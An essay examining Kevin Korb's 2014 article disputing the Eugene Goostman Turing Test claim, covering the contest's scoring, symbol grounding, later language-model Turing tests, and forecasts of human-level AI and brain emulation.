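# Kevin Korb's commentary in The Conversation on AI, ethics and risk

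## The 2014 Turing Test claim and Korb's article

Kevin Korb is a philosopher of science and computer scientist in Melbourne who works on Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked variables that a computer can use to work out how evidence about one thing changes the odds of others. In June 2014, news reports announced that a chatbot, a program that converses in writing, was the first machine to pass the Turing Test. Korb disagreed that same week in *Is passing a Turing Test a true measure of artificial intelligence?* (2014), a short article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. He also asked what would show human-level machine intelligence, when it will come and what will follow. It is his only confirmed article on AI for the site.

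Korb had worked on both the philosophical and the engineering side of the subject. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he took a philosophy degree at Berkeley in 1976 and a master's in computer science at Indiana University in 1981, then spent most of the 1980s as a software engineer at Hewlett-Packard, Synapse Computer and Tandem Computers. His years in industry are relevant because his forecast for AI relies heavily on how slowly people get better at writing software. He finished a doctorate in the philosophy of science at Indiana in 1992, joined Monash University the same year and became a Reader, a senior academic rank, in 2003. He and his Monash colleague Ann Nicholson wrote the textbook *Bayesian Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2004. Its second edition, according to Bayesian Intelligence, covers both reasoning with networks and discovering their causal structure. In 2018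 he was chief investigator of a Monash project to help intelligence analysts reason with Bayesian networks. He told Monash Lens that year, in *Bayesian networks research helping intelligence analysts get it right*, that "the vast majority of things of interest to us are related probabilistically". He is now an honorary senior fellow in historical and philosophical studies at the University of Melbourne, whose page *Dr Kevin Korb* also lists papers on AI ethics from 2021 and 2022.

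Korb had also written about ethics before the article. In 2010 he and three co-authors published *Evolving Ethics*. His Monash home page, *Kevin B. Korb*, describes the book as using computer simulations of evolving utilitarian agents to investigate ethical problems.

The Conversation's professional editors work with researchers to turn what they know into journalism, as MPavilion's *The Conversation* explains. Other outlets may reprint the articles under a Creative Commons licence. Both the editing and the reprinting are relevant to Korb's piece, which exists in two versions with noticeably different wording.

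### The contest at the Royal Society

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in the 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth debating, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In Korb's summary, a machine that can fool humans into thinking it is human "must be at least as intelligent as a normal human".

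Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the question of whether machines can do this from the question of whether doing it would show any thought or intelligence. The organisers of the 2014 contest set out to answer the first question and used Turing's prediction as their pass mark.

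The contest took place at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014, the second day being the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah organised it. Warwick was then deputy vice-chancellor for research at Coventry University and a visiting professor at the University of Reading, whose engineering school put on the event. Thirty judges each tested all five chatbots once, for a total of 150 tests. Warwick and Shah (2015) describe the procedure in *Can machines think?*. The judge sat at a split screen, with a person on one side and a program on the other, and had five minutes in total to type to both. Judges knew that each pair consisted of one human and one machine, and at the end they marked each party as human, machine or "unsure". The hidden humans were told only to be themselves and not to give away who they were.

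The winner was Eugene Goostman, a program that its developers presented as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. Vladimir Veselov, its lead developer, said in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) that they chose this character because a boy of that age can claim to know anything, and nobody is surprised when he doesn't. Ten of the 30 judges (33%) failed to identify Goostman as a machine. The next best program, Elbot, reached 27%, and Cleverbot came last with 7%.

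Warwick and Shah later published all ten of the conversations in which Goostman escaped detection. The judges sent the program between four and nine messages each. In all ten conversations, it asked about the judge's job or home town, often straight after failing to answer a question. When one judge asked what it had eaten for breakfast, it complained about being given "the third degree". Warwick and Shah credit its success to this habit of taking over the conversation, along with its character and occasional spelling mistakes. The character's age probably mattered less than the press coverage suggested. Of the judges who took Goostman for a person, four thought it was a non-native speaker of English, but only two thought it was a teenager, and one thought it was an adult native speaker.

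The scoring has a bigger problem. The university announced that Goostman had convinced 33% of the judges, or ten out of 30, that it was human. Six of those ten marked it as human, and the other four marked it "unsure". Warwick and Shah count an unsure verdict as a failure to make what Turing called "the right identification", which is a fair reading of Turing's sentence. But under the rule in the university's press release, a computer passes if judges mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time, and six out of 30 is 20%. Even with the unsure verdicts included, Goostman passed by one judge, since nine out of 30 would have been exactly 30%.

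None of this was public in June 2014. The public instead had Warwick's statement that he was "proud to declare that Alan Turing's Test was passed for the first time". He anticipated the objection that other programs had already passed, saying that this event involved more simultaneous comparisons than any earlier one, was independently verified and did not restrict topics.

### Korb's three questions

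Korb's article appeared within days. He opens by arguing that programs had "passed" in this loose sense since the 1960s, and that passing is easier for a program that imitates someone of limited knowledge or talks to people already inclined to believe in it. He then turns to what he considers the real issues. He agrees with the philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad that the Turing Test leaves out symbol grounding, the connection between words and the things they stand for. But he thinks passing a "genuine" Turing Test would still be a major achievement, enough to set off the Technological Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence. On timing, he calls every date before 2029 "just silly" and finds 500 years a more reasonable estimate for emulating a human brain in software. He expects the consequences to be massive, wants people to start work on the ethics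 now, and would rather build a real ethics into AIs than enslave them.

Korb's historical argument is not a complete answer to Warwick. His first example is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot. Korb says that Weizenbaum's secretary typed to the program believing she was talking to Weizenbaum himself. But nobody had asked her to judge anything, and she had no human to compare it with. Warwick's judges knew that one of their two correspondents was a machine, and two-thirds of them picked Goostman out. ELIZA therefore shows Korb's larger point, that a program can easily fool someone who isn't looking for one, but it doesn't show that an earlier program had passed a test like the one at the Royal Society.

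### Two versions of the article

A second version of the piece appears on what Korb describes as the official blog of Bayesian Intelligence. People sometimes mistake it for his personal blog, but he keeps a separate one, BayesianWatch, for his own posts on argument. In a footnote to the Bayesian Intelligence version, Korb calls the text a version of the article The Conversation published "after some fairly heavy-handed editing". He does not say who changed what, but comparing the two texts makes the differences clear.

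| Subject | The Conversation | Blog version |
|---|---|---|
| Goostman's "pass" | "this isn't the first time" | "passed yet again" |
| Kevin Warwick | No mention by name | "expert" Professor Warwick, with the quotation marks |
| Turing's 30% figure | An expression of caution, not a condition of the test | The same, and using it to claim a pass is "an absurd abuse" |
| AI by the year 2000 | "suggested Alan Turing" | "not really Turing" |
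| Programs before Goostman | ELIZA and PARRY, a simulated paranoid schizophrenic | Both, plus a 1996 generator of mock-postmodern prose by the Monash student Andy Bulhak |

Most of these differences are in tone. The Conversation's version mentions only unnamed "publicity seekers", while the blog version identifies them. The blog version also has more features of an academic paper, including a reference to Korb's 2007 work on building ethics into AI. The Conversation's version briefly explains the Singularity for readers who have never heard of it.

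The two versions differ in substance on the year 2000. In both, Korb first describes Turing's prediction for that year, which was that a program would fool an average interrogator 30% of the time in a five-minute chat. That is far short of human-level intelligence. The Conversation version then contradicts this by listing 2000 as Turing's failed date for achieving AI, alongside 1967 for the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. The blog's "not really Turing" removes the contradiction and is the better guide to what Korb thought.

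Despite edits to the jokes and insults, the two versions agree on everything else that matters to Korb's argument. Both include the 2029 threshold, the 500 years, the doubts about enslaving AIs and the call for a built-in ethics, in nearly the same words.

### The response

Few reactions to the article are documented. The science news site Phys.org republished it on 11 June 2014 and kept its links, including one to slides on AI ethics that Korb had prepared for an Australian Singularity Summit in 2010. Two sentences under the blog version, apparently a reader's comment, propose a consciousness test instead of the Turing Test and dismiss symbol grounding because "language is not symbolic". These reactions don't suggest that Korb's article changed the debate.

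He was also one of many critics. By 10 June the press was covering the objections themselves, and *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (Physics Today, 2014) gave more space to the contest's flaws than to its result. One complaint was that early reports had called Goostman a supercomputer, which the University of Reading later corrected to "computer programme".

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson rebutted the claim in *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman," the Chatbot that's All Over the News*, where he published his exchange with a version of the program that was then online. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, Goostman put off answering and said it had forgotten to ask where he was from, the same line it had used on several of the Royal Society judges. Asked how many legs a camel has, it guessed "something between 2 and 4".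 Like Korb, Aaronson notes that Turing offered the 30% figure as a prediction, not as a condition for passing, and blames Warwick. He also blames the journalists who repeated the claim uncritically. He does not blame Veselov, who, he reports, had said that the rules made the contest easier and that there was "no scientific breakthrough, but lots of media noise".

Aaronson also sent his readers to an older paper by Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist who had studied the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition. Shieber compared pursuing AI through such contests, where each program fools ever more naive people, to trying to achieve powered flight by jumping higher and higher on a pogo stick. Korb made a similar complaint in his remark about audiences "predisposed to accept" a program's authenticity.

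Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, objected on much the same grounds in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. He too noted that Turing had set no 30% boundary, and he cited PARRY as an earlier program that had done at least as well with psychiatrists as judges. Even Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whose date of 2029 Korb was arguing against, criticized the claim, as Mols (2014) noted in *chattbot eugene passes turing test*. Korb's verdict on Goostman was therefore the common one among people who knew the field, and others argued against the contest more fully than he did.

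Korb disagreed with some of them about how much a proper test would be worth. Shanahan called Turing's thought experiment "fraught with problems anyway", and Mols thought the test outdated, partly because it gives an all-or-nothing answer about something that comes in degrees. Korb accepted that the test had limits but held that a machine able to pass a genuine one would change the world.

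## Does passing the Turing Test show intelligence?

### Where the 30% figure comes from

Warwick had a better case than his critics usually acknowledged. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) gave only one success rate for the game, his 70% forecast. He offered it as his answer to "the more accurate form of the question", how well a machine would do at the game. So anyone staging the game in 2014 had a time limit, a type of judge and a percentage from Turing. Warwick could add that his judges were free to ask about anything.

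Korb replied that Turing meant the numbers as an expression of caution, and the text supports him. The forecast begins with "I believe", and a few lines later Turing defends publishing such conjectures because they "suggest useful lines of research". He sets his standard for success at the start of the paper, using a parlour game. A man and a woman hide from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which, while the man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often". The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited the paper for a 2004 collection, takes this as the scoring rule, so the machine has to match the man's success rate. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, read Turing the same way and treat the 70% figure as a separate prediction.

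On this reading, 30% could have been a pass. A machine that fools the interrogator in 30% of games has matched men if they also manage 30%, but has failed if they manage 50%. The organisers of the 2014 contest never ran the man-and-woman game, so they had no such rate to compare Goostman with. Researchers usually use 50% instead, the error rate of an interrogator who is guessing. One of Warwick's Reading colleagues mixed up the two standards in The Independent's *How the Turing Test was passed…and why it matters*, which gives the criterion as being "indistinguishable from a human" and then cites the 70%, even though an interrogator who is right 70% of the time can tell machine from human.

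The contest was also too small to show much. Goostman passed the university's threshold by a single judge, though nine out of 30 would still have met Turing's limit of "not more than 70 per cent" correct identifications. For ten out of 30, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the true rate from a small sample, runs from about 19% to 51%. With many more judges, Goostman might have ended up well below 30% or near 50%. If only the six judges who positively marked it as human count, the interval is about 10% to 37%. Neither count establishes that the program could reliably beat 30%.

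### ELIZA, PARRY and Cleverbot

Korb's main example of an earlier pass is wrong. He cites Weizenbaum's 1976 book for the story that ELIZA fooled Weizenbaum's secretary. Berry and Ciston (2024), who research the history of ELIZA, quote Weizenbaum's own account, in which the secretary had watched him work on the program for months and "therefore surely knew it to be merely a computer program". After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* has the same story. ELIZA hadn't deceived her, but the fact that she confided in something she knew was a program is a good reason to worry about human judges.

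PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid schizophrenic, is a better example than ELIZA. Wellyanto and colleagues note that PARRY was explicitly tested on whether people could tell it from a human, while ELIZA became a candidate for the Turing Test by accident and over Weizenbaum's objections. PARRY also illustrates Korb's explanation of why these programs succeed. An evasive, off-topic answer is strong evidence of a machine when the other party is supposed to be an ordinary adult, but much weaker evidence when it is supposed to be a paranoid patient or a 13-year-old writing in a foreign language, because a real person of that kind might answer the same way. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the psychologist Gary Marcus made this complaint about Goostman, which he thought succeeded through "ploys" that masked its limitations. A willing audience helps in a different way, because it starts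 out thinking the other party is more likely to be human.

Korb doesn't mention the strongest precedent. In September 2011, at a festival in Guwahati, India, 30 volunteers each typed for four minutes to an unknown partner, according to Physics Today's *Software passes Turing test* (2011). Half of them were talking to the chatbot Cleverbot, which was rated 59.3% human, while the real people were rated only 63.3% human. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* (2014) reported that 59% of 1,334 conversation partners had judged Cleverbot human. But the 1,334 were votes, and Guinness World Records' *Highest score in a live Turing test* describes them as rating how human each conversation seemed on a scale from 0 to 10. The 59.3% therefore measures how human Cleverbot seemed, and isn't directly comparable to the 33% of judges who took Goostman for a human.

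Cleverbot came last in the 2014 contest, with 7%. It had presumably not got much worse in three years, but the format was harder because judges now compared it directly with a real person. The two results support both Korb's claim that programs had "passed" before and Warwick's claim that simultaneous comparison made his contest different. Huma Shah, Warwick's co-organiser, had doubted Cleverbot's earlier result. In The Kurzweil Library's *Software tricks people into thinking it is human* (2011), she asked whether the participants had interacted with a chatbot before.

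### Symbol grounding

Searle would deny that a program showed understanding even if it matched people in open conversation. In his 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. The person receives questions in Chinese, looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the rules prescribe and sends back answers that a Chinese speaker finds sensible. The person understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so good answers can't prove understanding.

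In Harnad's version, someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary would go from one meaningless definition to the next forever. Harnad thought some words have to connect to things directly, through perception and action, so that a system can pick out a zebra as well as define one. He therefore wanted a harder test that includes what a robot can do in the world. Searle thought a robot body wouldn't help, because a camera would only send more symbols into the room. Korb cites both men for the view that intelligence "must be able to engage with the real world", but that view is Harnad's, not Searle's.

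At the end of his paper, Turing considers giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and then teaching it English. He wanted researchers to try this as well as abstract tasks like chess. But his test uses only typed text, so it doesn't check whether a machine can recognise or handle anything it talks about.

Korb can accept the grounding objection and still call a genuine pass a major achievement. The objection is that a pass wouldn't prove human-like intelligence, but passing could still be extremely hard. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised an older objection in 1956, that a machine could in principle pass by looking up its replies in a table of every possible conversation. Copeland answers that such a table would be astronomically large, and that Turing only needed his claim to hold for machines that could exist in the real world. Korb doesn't spell it out, but he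 can argue similarly that any machine that could actually be built and could withstand long questioning by sceptics would need wide knowledge and real skill in reasoning, whether or not its words were grounded.

Korb's position has two weak points. Later in the article he writes of "passing the true Turing Test and achieving a genuine Artificial Intelligence" as if they were one event, but if Harnad is right, they are not. He also gives no protocol for a genuine test, so anyone can always dismiss a disappointing pass as not genuine.

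### Language models in the three-party test

That problem became practical with large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran a much better experiment than the 2014 contest in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the hidden human. The interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to choose which was human, with no "unsure" option. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

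Some models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus background such as recent news. Others also received the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the program as the human. The last column comes from a later replication.

| Program | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
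|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | – |

Across both groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73% of its games and ELIZA won 23%. ELIZA was included to check that participants were trying, since a rate near 50% could just mean they were guessing. They identified ELIZA far more often than chance. They also chose GPT-4.5 over the real person significantly more often than chance, which random guessing can't explain.

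These results also show that the 2014 threshold was low. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 36% of its games overall, so it would have passed under the Royal Society rule even though interrogators correctly identified the human almost two-thirds of the time. If only outright "human" verdicts count, Goostman scored 20%, about the same as ELIZA. This comparison is rough because the 2014 judges could say they were unsure, but it fits Korb's view that Goostman was no great advance on the programs of the 1960s.

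### Longer and harder tests

Jones and Bergen repeated the short, five-minute experiment with 205 new participants and a fixed 15 minutes. Conversations had a median of 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell real group discussions from simulated ones, and longer conversations were not significantly easier to identify either.

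Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed the time limit and ran the test in Finnish, where they expected the model to do worse. They also asked the model to write its own persona prompt. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose GPT-5.2 and three were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but only two of the 23 judgements that relied on it were correct. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average. With so few judges, the true accuracy could still be around two-thirds.

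Other tests are harder for the machine. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a spoken version in which human judges were right about 73% of the time. Turing had asked for typed answers so that tone of voice wouldn't help the interrogator, and voice does seem to help. Wellyanto and colleagues had a model imitate one of the researchers in chats with that person's friends and colleagues. Interrogators preferred the model to a friend imitating the same researcher in seven of ten rounds, and the real person to the model in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, so the study mainly offers a promising design.

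Even in the transcripts that fooled people, the machine's writing was clearly different from a person's. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could identify the human in 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute experiments. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right 89% of the time and the language model Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, compared with 55% for the original interrogators. The newer models may have had an advantage, since their training could have included text from the models they were judging.

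### Which of Korb's objections survive

These experiments use 50% as the standard, so the complaint about the 30% figure doesn't apply to them. Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that one of their two conversation partners was a machine, so they weren't predisposed to believe. But they were laypeople with no training in detection, and nobody has yet shown how experts would do in the same set-up.

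Korb's point about limited characters is harder to dismiss. GPT-4.5 played a shy 19-year-old who types in slang, which gave it an excuse for short, uninformative answers, much as Goostman had an excuse for ignorance. Without the persona, its win rate fell by half. Jones and Bergen respond that every program needs instructions, and that tricks alone can't make a machine seem more human than the real person beside it. I think the second point is too strong, because interrogators often judged by style, and a machine with a well-chosen style can seem more human than a real person who isn't performing.

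Their own data support the same conclusion. The most common reasons for a verdict concerned linguistic style, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators were unusually accurate when they judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something. Turing foresaw a version of this when he remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic.

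Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen adds that the models can appear human but are less able to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The Finnish result weakens the claim that they are less able to figure this out, since GPT-5.2 wrote a persona that worked. The conclusion about humanlikeness is well supported, and it means that passing in a short chat is poor evidence of the broad reasoning ability that would make a genuine pass as important as Korb expected. Models may well have that ability, but the evidence has to come from harder tasks.

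None of the typed experiments tested grounding. Questions about human experiences, one possible way to test it through conversation, were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's study, probably because the training text is full of descriptions of them. In Finland, judgements based on sensory or physical experience were no better than chance. Specialists may do better. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

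Many current models also handle images and act through software tools, which affects Harnad's objection more than Searle's. A model that can correctly label a new photograph of a zebra has part of the connection between word and thing that Harnad asked for. One that runs a command, reads the result and corrects its mistake is dealing with something outside its own text, though usually only other software. The review *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* describes an "embodied Turing test", in which machines must match the physical skills of living creatures, and both abilities fall well short of that. Passing such a test could largely answer Harnad's objection but not Searle's, because for Searle an image is just more symbols and no behaviour, however skilled, would prove understanding.

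## When human-level AI would arrive

Korb gives his figure of 500 years in reply to Ray Kurzweil, then a director of engineering at Google, who had predicted since 1999 that human-level AI would arrive by 2029. Korb takes that date more seriously than the earlier ones he calls silly, because Kurzweil "at least has a real argument", but he still thinks it very unlikely.

As an example of a silly date, Korb cites Herbert Simon, whom he calls "10 Years" Simon for predicting in 1957 that AI would succeed by 1967. Simon's predictions were narrower, including that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years later than Simon predicted. That is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but a thirty-year error doesn't support an estimate of five centuries.

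### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil's main idea, which he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, is that each generation of technology helps people build the next, so the computation a dollar buys grows exponentially. In remarks transcribed on the LifeArchitect page *Ray Kurzweil*, he says this amount has grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939, which is about 56 doublings, or one every year and a half. Extending the trend gives a date when a brain's worth of computation would become cheap.

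Cheap computation doesn't provide the programs to run on it. Kurzweil expected those to come from reverse-engineering the human brain, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The year before Korb's article, he also told Fortune that "both hardware and software are progressing exponentially" (O'Keefe, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, 2013). Korb's objection that the argument doesn't "really work for software" therefore denies something Kurzweil had already claimed.

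Kurzweil and Korb may have meant different things by software progress. In the transcribed remarks, Kurzweil multiplies hardware gains by software gains to get "computational efficiency", which is about how much computing a task needs. Korb means how quickly people can design, write and test programs. Algorithms can become far more efficient while programmers become only slightly faster. Korb's measure matters more if people have to write an AI by hand, and Kurzweil's matters more if the AI learns most of what it knows.

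Others shared Korb's expectation of a long wait. Kurzweil recalls that about 80% of the experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 agreed that human-level AI would come but thought it would take a hundred years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted "well over 100 years" and perhaps many hundreds, though his estimate was for machines that matched humans in consciousness as well as intelligence.

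### From "No Silver Bullet" to 500 years

Korb makes his case in one paragraph, which comes down to these steps:

1. Kurzweil's date requires software to improve roughly as hardware does.
2. Software improves much more slowly, as the software engineer Fred Brooks argued in 1986.
3. A human brain has about 10^14 synapses, or a hundred trillion connections between neurons. (The Conversation's web page has lost the superscript and reads "1014".)
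4. A software model of the brain would therefore be many orders of magnitude larger than any software project so far.
5. Finishing it by 2029 is a remote prospect, and 500 years is "far more reasonable".

Fred Brooks argued that software would not keep up with hardware. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1987, in IEEE Computer) distinguishes the accidental difficulties of programming, such as clumsy languages and slow machines, from the essential difficulty of working out a large and precise set of interlocking concepts. Better tools remove only the accidental difficulties. High-level programming languages, the biggest advance up to then, had made programmers about five times as productive, and Brooks expected later tools to help less. He concluded that no single development would bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He also wrote that we could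 never expect twofold gains in software every two years, which contradicts Kurzweil.

But Brooks was more hopeful than Korb's use of him suggests. He thought that a disciplined effort to combine many smaller innovations "should indeed yield an order-of-magnitude improvement". Suppose that a brain model is a million times larger than the largest existing project. If productivity rose tenfold every decade, programmers would be a million times as productive after 60 years. For that to take 500 years, each tenfold gain would have to take more than 80 years. Brooks made no forecast beyond a decade, so neither figure is his, and nothing in his essay implies 500 years. Korb doesn't show how he got the number, and it is best read as "a very long time".

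The number of synapses is a poor measure of the size of the software. According to Brooks, programs are hard to scale up because their parts are all different, and when two parts are alike, programmers turn them into one subroutine. In a brain model, one short piece of code can likewise describe how a synapse works, and the computer can run it a hundred trillion times with different numbers. Those numbers are data, so nobody has to write them as lines of code.

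Synapses are more like the parameters of a language model, the adjustable numbers that training sets automatically. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the parameters of its Large 4 model for anyone to download, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Its one trillion (10^12) parameters are a hundredth of Korb's figure for synapses. The company trained the model from scratch in about two months on 4,000 processors, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Large 4 shows that a system can have an enormous number of parts without being an enormous programming project, though it isn't one per cent of a brain, since a real synapse is more complicated than a single number.

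Korb acknowledges part of the problem. He admits that in Turing's time he might have said the same about "some hypothetical 'Internet'", and that nobody seems to have mastered predicting how long software will take. He concedes more than he suggests with the Internet example, because no one organised and completed the Internet as a single project. Thousands of groups added to it over decades, each using what was already there. Brooks recommended building software in much the same way, and his model was the brain, which he said is "grown, not built".

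### The state of brain emulation

Copying a brain is still extremely hard, but mostly because of a lack of data, which is not the reason Korb gave. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. An emulation needs recordings of a living brain's activity, a map of its wiring and a working computer model that combines them. According to the report, a lack of data limits the models more fundamentally than a lack of computing power. No method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers have, however, used large computing clusters to run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, with much simplified neurons.

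The table combines their account with the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete wiring map; models reproduce specific behaviours |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete wiring maps; basic whole-brain models; full emulation perhaps three to eight years away |
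| Mouse | 70 million | Models of some regions, including 230,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Simplified simulations only; emulation "likely a few decades away" |

The largest wiring map so far covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million synapses. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe it as the result of a decade-long partnership and say that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach". In 2020 their team's record was 21 million connections. At that rate of growth, maps would reach 10^14 synapses in the early 2070s. Two data points make a very weak trend, and a map is only one part of an emulation, but that date is closer to the Allen Institute's few decades than to Korb's five centuries.

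Cost could easily slow brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues put recent zebrafish mapping at roughly $100 per neuron, down from an estimated $16,500 for the first roundworm map. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. Most of the money would pay for people to check the computer's tracing. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites estimates of $200–300 million for imaging a mouse brain and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. Korb was right that emulating a human brain would be a gigantic undertaking, but much of the work is measurement, and better AI could make the checking much cheaper.

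Even a complete map of a brain's wiring leaves a lot out. In March 2026 Michael Andregg of Eon Systems announced, in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), that his company had connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body and reached "91% behavior accuracy". The model used the wiring, the number of synapses in each connection, whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, and a very simple rule for when neurons fire. By September other people were posting videos of virtual flies playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find didn't cover the whole path from sensation to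 movement. One had been trained so heavily on a single song that it barely used what the virtual fly could see.

Mineault has the stronger argument. Simple wiring models reproduce some real behaviour, which is impressive given how little they contain, but moving a simulated body is much easier than reproducing a particular fly. Stanford researchers are taking a different approach for humans, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). They plan to train a model of the human brain on data collected over five years, though it is unclear whether this will work or be useful. A model that learned to match those data would be a simulation unless it also reproduced the causes behind them.

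### Progress without copying a brain

Korb treats an estimate for brain emulation as an estimate for human-level AI without defending the step. Even a correct estimate for emulation could be wrong for AI, because although a good enough copy of a human brain should have human-level intelligence, something else might have it too, just as an aircraft can fly without being a copy of a bird. Max Schons, who led the brain emulation report, told the Allen Institute that language models are brain simulators "in a sense", because they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture. Developers have made most of the recent progress towards human-level AI with these models.

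The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a good measure of that progress on ordinary paid work. It contains 240 projects, mostly past work bought from experienced freelancers, in fields including game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the original brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's version. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% thirteen months later, about twice the score of the next models in the company's comparison.

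This isn't human-level AI. The model still fails on more than half of the projects, and Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that need physical work, conversations with a client or a long wait before anyone can judge the result. They also made sure each brief had enough information to finish the job. Fred Brooks thought that deciding exactly what to build was the hardest part of making software. The freelancer or the client had already done much of that here, so the index can't show that AI has overcome this difficulty.

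In 2014 Korb took the slow improvement of human programmers as a guide to the next five centuries, but within twelve years machines were doing a substantial part of the programming. This undermines his view that progress has to wait for programmers to get better at writing software. Brooks considered AI as a possible "silver bullet" and rejected it, mainly because the AI of the 1980s meant speech recognition, image recognition and systems of expert rules. Current models write programs themselves. Anthropic reports that the new models helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". AI is also starting to speed up AI research. None of this measures a tenfold gain in productivity across the software industry.

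His forecast has therefore failed in one important respect. The difficulty of emulating a brain was never a good reason to rule out human-level AI before 2029, and a date of 2027 or 2028 is no longer silly, even if it proves wrong. His estimate of 500 years for brain emulation remains untested. People working on it now expect it to take decades, though they have not yet emulated a fly.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

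In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing Test by 2029, the date Kurzweil had predicted. The winner chooses a charity to receive the proceeds. The Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking, administers the bet.

The agreed test is much harder than the one at the Royal Society. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. The machine has to fool at least two of the judges and do well when they rank all four candidates by how human they seem. The language models that passed a Turing test in 2025 did so in conversations of only five minutes.

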